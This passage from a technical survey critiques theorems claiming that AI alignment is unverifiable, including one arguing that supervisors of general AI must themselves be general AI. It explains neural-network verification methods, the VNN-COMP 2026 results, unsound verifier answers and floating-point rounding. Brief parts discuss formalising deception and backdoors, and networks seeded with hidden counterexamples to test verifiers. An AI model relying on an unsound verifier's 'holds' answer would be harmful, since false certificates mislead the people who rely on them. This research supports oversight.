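*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) treats feedforward networks and general programs separately. Rice's theorem covers architectures that can simulate every Turing machine. For feedforward ReLU networks, Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness of verification, so no verifier is sound, complete and runs in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. Agarwal accepts that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision do not meet the conditions of Rice's theorem, so only the hardness result applies to them.

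Agarwal's other theorem, which is meant to hold even if P = NP, is that no sound polynomial-time verifier can certify every aligned system. The proof assumes that the verifier can only run a system on chosen inputs. Finitely many tests leave some inputs untested, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may differ only on those inputs.

This limits testing, but a verifier can also read the weights. Agarwal's main example is a classifier with one parameter θ, which outputs 1 when x > θ and counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. A verifier that can read θ can check alignment with one comparison. A tester who can't read θ can still settle every case except θ = 0.05 by running the classifier at x = 0.05. If the theorem covered verifiers that read weights, it would also prove that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make the linear properties of ReLU networks decidable in polynomial time.

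Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval bounds confirmed this on squares covering up to 49% of that area, but not on squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal says this confirms the theorem, but the interval method uses the weights, and its bounds are loose. The lines where the 32 units switch on or off divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact verifier could settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs.

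### Systems that change their own code

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) assumes an AI system that can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction. A computable rule turns each program into its next version, and its effect depends only on what the program computes. A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its next version. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version keeps the current one's status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

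For some update rules, but not all, Gumbau Mezquita is right to infer that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will remain so. If the rule replaces every program with the same unsafe program, the theorem's conditions hold, but an algorithm can correctly answer "it will become unsafe" for every safe program. The inference is correct for other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and the next version, when given input 0, first runs the current version on input 1 and outputs 0 only if that run finishes. Whether a safe program stays safe then depends on whether the run halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

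The paper also concludes that a certificate can last only if the system stops changing what it computes. But if a developer restricts the rule so that every version keeps the same output filter, the system can change forever and still retain the property that the filter enforces. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem does not cover such rules, but objects that the restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The size of the reduction depends on the filter, and the theorem doesn't measure it.

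In an argument against Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide any one finite system, but argues that a guarantee must hold for every finite configuration the system might adopt. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. This theorem, again, concerns all sentences at once, and some individual sentences can still be proved. For example, a proof that a program sorts correctly covers memories of every size.

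Gumbau Mezquita further argues that anything able to supervise a general AI must be a general AI itself, so each supervisor needs its own supervisor. This assumes that a weaker supervisor can only observe behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker doesn't need to observe behaviour. It can be a short program that always halts and can check proofs about programs much more complex than itself, although someone still has to find the proofs.

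### An argument from the complexity of data

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers single interactions instead of whole programs. A string x encodes an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should obey. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is small for a string of a million zeros and almost certainly large for a record of a million coin tosses. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed positive fraction of the strings of that length comply with the policy. It follows that compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex.

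The verifier is a sound formal system whose proofs a program can list. Hasan proves that for every large enough n, this system cannot prove, for any string x, both that x complies and that K(x) > n. If it could, a program could list proofs until it found one of this form, and then print x. That program contains only the rules of the system and the number n, so its length is about log n bits plus a constant. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

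The theorem doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. The system cannot prove that an interaction x has high complexity, K(x) > n, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, but it may still be able to prove that x is compliant. Suppose x contains a million bits of camera noise and the speed a car chose, and the policy sets a limit of 50 km/h. A verifier can confirm compliance by comparing the speed with the limit, even though it cannot prove that the noise has no shorter description.

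Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each interaction. But the verifier in the theorem already accepts a separate proof for each x, so the limit, if it existed, would apply to this proposal too. Pérez-Acle's result on rulebooks establishes the kind of limit Hasan describes, but for programs, whose behaviour is harder to check than a single recorded output.

### Agents and bounded checks

A defender of these arguments can reply that AI systems increasingly resemble general programs. Melo and colleagues cite agents that write and run their own code, and reasoning methods that insert the word "Wait" when a model is about to stop, to make it continue. With unlimited memory and a few simple tools, even a finite-precision transformer can simulate any Turing machine. CSER argued in 2021 that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. They still can, but agents that run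 code they have just written aren't built that way.

Developers can enforce some rules without predicting what a program will do. If the environment provides no way to perform a forbidden operation, no program running there can perform it. This method cannot enforce a requirement that a program produce an answer, because blocking operations cannot make a program finish.

With limits on memory and running time, both rules are decidable in principle, but checking them may still be infeasible. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first T steps must take nearly T steps on some program. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on its own code and have time left to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking the safety of a sufficiently expressive policy is co-NP-complete even if the user tolerates some error.

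Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems with about 2^80 states to check rather than 2^1,000,000. At a billion states per second, one computer would need about 38 million years to check 2^80 states, so even these smaller systems require methods that avoid checking every state. However, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, these are worst-case limits. They do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

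Whether the alignment of arbitrary programs is decidable hardly depends on how a computer represents real numbers, because the text of a program is finite. The problem is undecidable for a BSS machine with rational constants and for a Turing machine, whether the programs compute with exact rationals or with approximations. A BSS machine with a suitable real constant could decide it, but again only by looking up answers stored in that constant. Finite-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable only if the total memory is also limited.

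### What nobody has specified

All these theorems assume that someone has already defined the property. Melo and colleagues start with a judge function and set aside the task of finding it, which they call outer alignment. Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined objective. A device that solved the halting problem would overcome Rice's theorem but would still need a definition of honesty to check programs against, and even a perfect definition would not by itself provide an algorithm that could check every program.

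Researchers have formalised several narrower concerns, including some kinds of backdoor. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds certificates for parts of systems built around language models, for example to show that evidence supports an answer or that an agent's action meets stated conditions.

| Concern | Formal version | What the formal version omits |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | No run performs a listed operation | Harm caused by permitted operations |
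| Secrecy | Published output is the same for either value of a secret | Leaks through timing |
| Responsiveness | Every input eventually gets a valid answer | Deadlines and the quality of the answer |
| Support for answers | The supplied evidence supports the answer | Errors in the evidence |
| Honesty, absence of deception | No agreed version | – |
| Following the user's intention | No agreed version | – |

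A formal definition doesn't ensure that certificates will be available. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* includes a certificate about how edits to a text affect its embedding, the vector that represents the text. This certificate relies on an inequality that held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

Honesty is difficult to define even for a single statement. A formula that requires every statement to be true would classify honest mistakes as lies, and it needs a formal account of truth on every topic. One that requires statements to match what the system believes needs a definition of belief in terms of weights and activations. Deception also involves an aim to mislead, and two systems might give the same output for every input although only one has that aim. In that case, absence of deception is not a property of the function computed,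 so Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

Großmann observes that "intention" is ambiguous too, since it can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Großmann separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of finding out what people want, predicting the effects of actions, and keeping up as values change. For example, helping a company to optimise a protein interaction may be harmless today but dangerous later, if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. AI systems may also change the values people judge them by. One proposal is to align AI with principles that people choose through a fair process, but someone then has to define what makes a process fair.

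Yao argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible because it lacks a specification. On this view, developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but they need the complete list to produce adequate training examples. Yao confuses stating a rule with listing its cases. The rule that a list must be in order fits on one line and covers infinitely many lists. People can also recognise many dishonest answers without defining honesty, so they can provide examples. But examples do not define the correct answer for cases nobody has judged, so a verifier has nothing to check those cases against.

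Großmann makes a related point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that combines a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. Its guarantees hold only if the specification captures what people want and the world model is accurate enough, and the verifier cannot establish either condition.

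## How verification tools obtain answers

Verification tools often settle questions about individual networks in seconds or minutes. The limits in the previous sections concern worst cases and whole families of networks. A tool can avoid them by accepting only some networks, properties and input sets, or by answering "unknown" when it cannot decide. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, distinguishes constraint-based methods, which are complete, from abstraction-based methods, which approximate the network's behavior on a whole set of inputs at once. The leading tools do most of their computation with approximate bounds and the rest with an exact search.

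We can illustrate how verification tools obtain answers with the example network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). Let x lie between 0 and 2, and let the property be f(x) ≤ 1.2. The property holds with a margin of 0.2, because the largest value of f on this interval is 1.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each number in the network from the ranges of the numbers before it. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 2·1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2·0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't rule out an output above 1.2, so a tool that stops here has to answer "unknown".

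The bounds are loose because the method ignores that both units have the same input. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first unit and x ≤ 1 in the second. The method's advantage is speed. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, estimate that it takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

Smaller input intervals give tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 1, the method finds that f lies between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, the upper bound is still 2, but repeatedly halving any piece where the proof fails proves the property with five pieces in total. The method cannot prove the exact bound f(x) ≤ 1, because on an interval from 1 to 1 + w it gives an upper bound of 1 + w, however small w is. Splitting is also impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

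### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. On the interval from 0 to 2, the first unit is always active, so ReLU(x) = x. The second unit may be active or inactive, so the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the kink at x = 1 and is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since f subtracts this unit twice, an upper bound on f uses the lower line:

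f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1).

With α = 0 this becomes f(x) ≤ x, and with α = 1 it becomes f(x) ≤ 2 − x. Both allow values up to 2. But with α = ½ the terms in x cancel, leaving f(x) ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting.

CROWN, a widely used version of this method, picks the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation similar to that used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so poor optimisation makes the bound less precise but still correct.

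Lemesle and colleagues' tool, PyRAT, often uses zonotopes instead. It writes x as 1 + ε, where ε can be any number from −1 to 1, and keeps the symbol ε in later formulas. The second unit then equals ε/2 + t for some t between 0 and ½. The output is (1 + ε) − 2(ε/2 + t). The ε terms, which interval arithmetic would have counted separately, cancel to leave 1 − 2t, which lies between 0 and 1.

### Branch and bound

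A slightly larger input set defeats the linear bounds. If x lies between −1 and 2, the first unit may be inactive too, and the best line above it is (2/3)(x + 1). The bound becomes

f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − 2α(x − 1),

which is 4α at x = −1 and 2 − 2α at x = 2. The best choice is α = ⅓, and it gives f(x) ≤ 4/3. The true maximum is still 1, but the tool has not proved f(x) ≤ 1.2.

Branch and bound splits such a query into cases and bounds each one separately. If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and f(x) = 0. If x ≥ 0, this is the earlier query, where f(x) ≤ 1. The tool discards every case in which the bounds prove the property, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits on another unit whose state is uncertain. For ReLU networks, this search is complete in exact arithmetic, like the search through activation patterns, but it is usually much faster because one bound can eliminate many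 patterns. If the bounds show that 280 of 300 units never switch, at most 2^20 patterns remain, or about a million.

A tool must also use the condition that defines each case. Suppose it splits the original interval, from 0 to 2, on the second unit. The output is 2 − x when this unit is active and x when it is inactive, and both expressions reach 2 somewhere on the whole interval. The active case requires x − 1 ≥ 0, so for any β ≥ 0,

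f(x) ≤ 2 − x + β(x − 1).

With β = 1 this gives f(x) ≤ 1. The inactive case works the same way, with x + β(1 − x) as the bound. In this example the tool could cut the interval at x = 1, but in a larger network the condition for a hidden unit cuts across the input box at an angle. The multipliers let a tool use such conditions without solving a linear program for every case. They are the β in α,β-CROWN, the most successful current tool.

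Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, takes a constraint-based approach. It starts with the network's linear equations and at first ignores the link between each unit's input and output. It then repairs units whose values violate that link, and splits into cases when repairs keep failing.

### Smooth activations

Tools also enclose sigmoid and tanh units between lines. Between 0 and 1, for example, the sigmoid is concave, so it lies above the line through its endpoints and below its tangent at the midpoint. The two lines are at most 0.009 apart on this interval. Halving an interval typically reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size.

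The gap matters when a property holds with little or no margin. In the earlier example, σ(x) + σ(−x) always equals 1. To prove that the sum is at most 1.001 for x between −1 and 1, a tool using linear bounds needs to split that range into only eight equal pieces, while one using plain intervals needs at least 463. If the margin shrinks by a factor of 100, linear bounds require about 10 times as many pieces and intervals about 100 times as many. With several inputs, the numbers can grow much faster. If the bound to prove is exactly 1, a branch-and-bound tool runs out of time, whereas a delta-complete procedure would report a near-violation.

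Most practical queries are less delicate. One set of networks in the 2026 tool competition predicts settings for electrical power grids and contains sigmoid, sine and cosine functions. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries about these networks. Their inputs are bounded, so the undecidability result for sine doesn't apply.

### Networks and questions that suit the tools

Developers can also train a network so that a tool can verify it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on attacked images makes networks robust in tests but leaves them hard to verify. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst error within the allowed distance, often one computed with interval arithmetic. Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds gives worse results, apparently because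 these bounds make the optimisation harder. The best current methods combine interval bounds with attacked images.

Certified training reduces accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were classified correctly under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with certified training, 14% of the queries about a wider network at 2/255 remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

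A narrow question is easier to settle, but the user may learn little from the answer. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries in a set about whether a robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a result for a negligible change may not reflect how robust a network is.

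However, some narrow questions have broad consequences, such as whether a set of states is an invariant of a control loop. Another set of 12 queries checks learned invariants for control tasks with two to six state variables, over the whole permitted range of states. Three tools settled all 12, finding that six were valid and that the other six had counterexamples.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools each year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks (sets of queries). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine, and tools that used a graphics processor had at most 24 GB of graphics memory.

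α,β-CROWN won again. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
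| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Certified training | Not stated | 3,072 or more | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
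| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The overall figure of 94% depends on which queries are included. Almost a third come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units, and without them the figure falls to 91%. The organisers of several image benchmarks also removed queries that a simple method could settle, which lowers the figure. So neither percentage estimates how often a tool will settle a new user's query.

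Progress is easier to see on fixed problems. The ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but the small vision transformers were much harder. Some VGG16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most units in a fixed state, while others change all 150,528 input values. Networks with many units whose state is uncertain are also harder to verify. One benchmark contains existing ReLU networks rewritten to compute the same function with more of these units, solely to make verification harder.

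Queries in the competition's new format can also refer to several copies of a network, which is necessary to express properties such as monotonicity. In one new benchmark of 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample to every query.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties for wrong answers.

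### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The queries allow each colour value to change by 1/255.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This is only weak evidence that ACT is better at verifying transformers. It settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed most queries with known counterexamples, so the competition could hardly detect a false proof on that benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark in 2023, but that these later turned out to be unsound because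 of problems with an external solver.

No tool has verified a complete language model of practical size. In SafeNLP, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the queries cover only the small classifier that takes this list as input. Each query uses a box around the lists for known rewordings of a sentence, so the list for a new rewording may fall outside the box.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) say that current verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they verify GPT-2, a model from 2019, one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret such models through a simpler network that imitates part of a layer. They prove a bound on how far the imitation can differ from the original on inputs near a given sentence. For one imitation at layer 1, the typical bound was below 1 in every coordinate, but altered inputs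 changed GPT-2's own values by similar amounts. Errors were larger in later layers. The results don't combine into a guarantee for the whole model, because Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from sampled sentences and do not prove that it contains everything the earlier layers can produce.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its method is based on a curved version of zonotopes. For input changes of 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of 480 queries about the second layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

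### Certificates from random samples

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it only has to run them. It replaces a classifier c with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate and chooses the class that c is most likely to give the result.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose c gives class A with probability at least p under this noise, where p is above ½. Then g also gives class A to every input within Euclidean distance

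R = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. The proof considers the worst possible shape for the region where c answers A. If x moves by a distance d, the probability of A falls most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates this region from the rest. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), which is above ½ whenever d is less than R.

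For a large network nobody can compute p exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. Suppose s = 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get class A. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989, which gives a radius of about 1.1. If the lower bound on p is not above ½, the program gives neither a certificate nor a counterexample, so the user can't tell whether g is unstable at x or the bound was too low.

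The confidence level means that, on any one input, the sampling procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. A user who certifies 10,000 images this way should therefore allow for about ten false certificates, without knowing which they are. More samples can reduce this risk but never eliminate it, whereas a correct proof holds for every input in its set. The certificate also applies only to g, so a developer who deploys c alone has no guarantee. Deploying g requires many runs of c for every prediction, and this sampling can pick the wrong class.

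Randomized smoothing can handle networks that other tools cannot. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, and certified that the classification stays correct within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. Sampling can certify every input within that distance only because smoothing limits how fast the class probabilities change.

### When a tool gives a wrong answer

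A tool that uses a sound method can still give false answers if its code has a bug. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If tools disagree, a tool that answered "fails" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN and CORA each received one penalty, ACT 10, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94. Agate, a new tool, received 955, and its developer blames a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The totals include penalties for missing counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a tool declared an unsafe network safe.

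The competition can also miss false proofs, because nobody notices one unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for the largest and smallest outputs and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless list 204 of them among the settled queries and penalise the tool only twice. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

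Benchmarks with known answers are a stronger test. One contains 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, translated into ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 correctly, but a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin, and also trained it on images altered by attacks so that it would classify other inputs correctly. They then discarded every counterexample that a stronger attack could find. A tool that reports a proof for one of the remaining cases must be wrong, because a counterexample is known. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A related benchmark in the 2026 competition led to eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

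Tools can also include safeguards against their own errors. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and looks for values outside the bounds it has computed, which would reveal an error. On a CPU, PyRAT can round every bound outwards so that rounding errors don't make its analysis unsound. These measures reduce the risk of a false answer, but the user still has to trust a large program.

### Proofs that another program can check

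A proof-producing verifier supports each "holds" answer with a record that a much simpler program can check. For f(x) ≤ 1.2 on the interval from 0 to 2, the record needs only two cases:

| Case | Output | Contradiction with f(x) > 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | f(x) = x | f(x) ≤ 1 |
| x ≥ 1 | f(x) = 2 − x | f(x) ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the interval, that each formula matches the network, and that the inequalities contradict each other. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split. For a larger network, the record lists multipliers for each case. Multiplying the linear inequalities by these numbers and adding the results produces an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities have no common solution.

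Omri Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in 2022. Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that this approach can test only the tool that produces the proofs. The proofs can also be very long. VNN-COMP already requires counterexamples for "fails" answers, and its organisers describe requiring proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

The checker might contain a bug, but it is small enough for researchers to prove its code correct, as they can for a simple certifier. James Tobler, Hira Syeda and Toby Murray (2025) wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification. Their program uses the earlier rule that compares the winning score's margin with a bound on the Lipschitz constant. They also showed that previous, unverified certifiers of the same kind could be unsound.

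A simple rule is easier to prove correct but less precise. For example, certifiers commonly bound the Lipschitz constant by multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor. For the example network these factors are √2 and √5, so the bound is √10, or about 3.2, although the true constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore less than a third of what the true constant would allow. Certifiers that use this bound are useful mainly for networks trained to keep it low.

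## From real arithmetic to floating-point execution

Most verification tools prove statements about a network's formula evaluated with exact real numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds nearly every intermediate result. If rounding moves an output across the limit a property sets, the property can hold for the formula and fail for the program. This seems to be rare for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but a proof has to rule it out, and few tools do.

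### One sum, three answers

The standard 64-bit floating-point format (double precision) keeps 53 significant binary digits. It contains every whole number up to 2^53, but only every second one from there to 2^54. So 2^53 + 1 is halfway between the neighboring stored numbers 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. By default, the processor rounds such a tie to the number whose last of the 53 digits is 0, which here is 2^53. A program that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right therefore gets 2^53 − 2^53 = 0, although the exact answer is 1.

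*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 to show that the order of operations matters. Reordering it as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Keeping the original order but rounding upwards gives (2^53 + 2) − 2^53 = 2. The format also matters, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant bits, but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

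Everyday numbers cause the same trouble near a decision boundary. Suppose a classifier adds three products, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and labels the input "high" if the sum is greater than 0.6 and "low" otherwise. None of these four numbers is an exact binary fraction, so the program stores the nearest one available. The label then depends on both the order and the format:

| Arithmetic | (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) |
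|---|---|---|
| Exact decimals | Equal to 0.6: "low" | Equal to 0.6: "low" |
| 64-bit | About 10^-16 above the stored 0.6: "high" | Equal to the stored 0.6: "low" |
| 32-bit | Equal to the stored 0.6: "low" | Equal to the stored 0.6: "low" |

There are more than 34 million ways to group the additions when summing ten products, and a unit in an image classifier may add thousands. The grouping a program uses depends on the processor, the memory, the software libraries and the number of inputs it handles at once. Szász and colleagues compared eight environments, combining two machine-learning libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images, and found that they did not all add in the same order. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the partial sums may combine in a different order on each run, so the same program can give different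 outputs for the same input.

### Soundness for the formula and for the program

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its "holds" answers are correct for the formula, and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed program. They define practical soundness relative to an environment, which includes the number format, the rounding rule and the possible orders of operations. The program's inputs are the members of X that the format can represent. If the order of operations can vary, an input may have several possible outputs, and all of them must meet P.

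Exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't make it practically sound, because the program still rounds. Interval arithmetic can help, but only if the verifier follows the program's order of operations. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right and encloses every result between two floating-point numbers. The first sum lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so the final interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains every answer above. If the verifier computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead, no step rounds, and the interval contains only 1. That is correct over the real numbers but excludes the 0 that a program returns when it evaluates the original expression from left to right.

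Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the program's output if it uses the program's own order of operations, format and rounding rule. If the program's order can vary, interval arithmetic done in some orders misses possible outputs. A verifier could search for the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that this search is NP-hard, like a closely related problem about rounding errors.

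Even a one-line function can lose a property when a program computes it in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15 + 3·2^-20. The stored numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below, so the second input's denominator, 16 + 3·2^-20, falls halfway between two of them. The processor rounds it up, which makes the quotient smaller.

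Manino and colleagues tested 57 such properties of activation functions on every possible 32-bit input and found that 13 failed. Sixteen of 58 properties of standard mathematical functions also failed.

Counterexamples don't always remain valid in floating-point execution either. Manino and colleagues translated networks from past VNN-COMP competitions into C and reran the counterexamples that other tools had found. For 2 of 208 unsafe properties, no known counterexample violated the property in the C program.

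### How often rounding breaks a certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the Dafny certifier in the previous section, whose guarantee assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates did exist, but only at tiny distances:

| Arithmetic of the program | Radii of the false certificates found |
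|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |

Murray searched around the certified test images at the radii researchers normally use for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificate for the 32-bit program. Most images pass the certifier's test by a comfortable margin, and the test overestimates how fast the network's output can change, which adds a second margin. Rounding errors would have to exceed the two margins combined to make a certificate false.

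But a verifier that analyzes only the formula does not check that the rounding errors are small. Researchers have found networks that were verified as robust at ordinary radii but are not robust when executed. None of the ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested detected every such case.

### Finite arithmetic is decidable but still hard

As the first section explained, every safety property of a feedforward network is decidable in finite-width arithmetic. Stored weights are exact, so it doesn't matter that no algorithm can compute the rounding of a number known only through approximations. The properties remain decidable when the order of addition varies, because each sum has finitely many orders. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the execution environment.

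Searching for a violation remains NP-complete for quantised networks with linear conditions (see the ReLU section). A violating input can again serve as the short proof, because it takes a fixed number of bits. If the program may add numbers in any order, the proof can also list the order used. The problem remains NP-hard because the reduction from 3SAT needs only the weights 0, 1 and ½ and sums no larger than the number of clauses, which even a short format can hold exactly.

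Alsmann and colleagues also consider dynamic quantisation, where a developer supplies a network with exact rational weights and separately names the format in which it will run. The format's width is then part of the instance, written as an ordinary number. A width of a million bits takes only 20 binary digits to write. They also compare linear conditions with bit-level ones, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The table gives the complexity of searching for a violation:

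| Network | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with a set number of exponent bits | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

For dynamic quantisation with linear conditions, the proof that the problem is in NP assumes that an algorithm can round the network to the chosen format in polynomial time. This is a strong assumption, because the format may have a million bits, and writing a single weight such as ⅓ would then take a million symbols.

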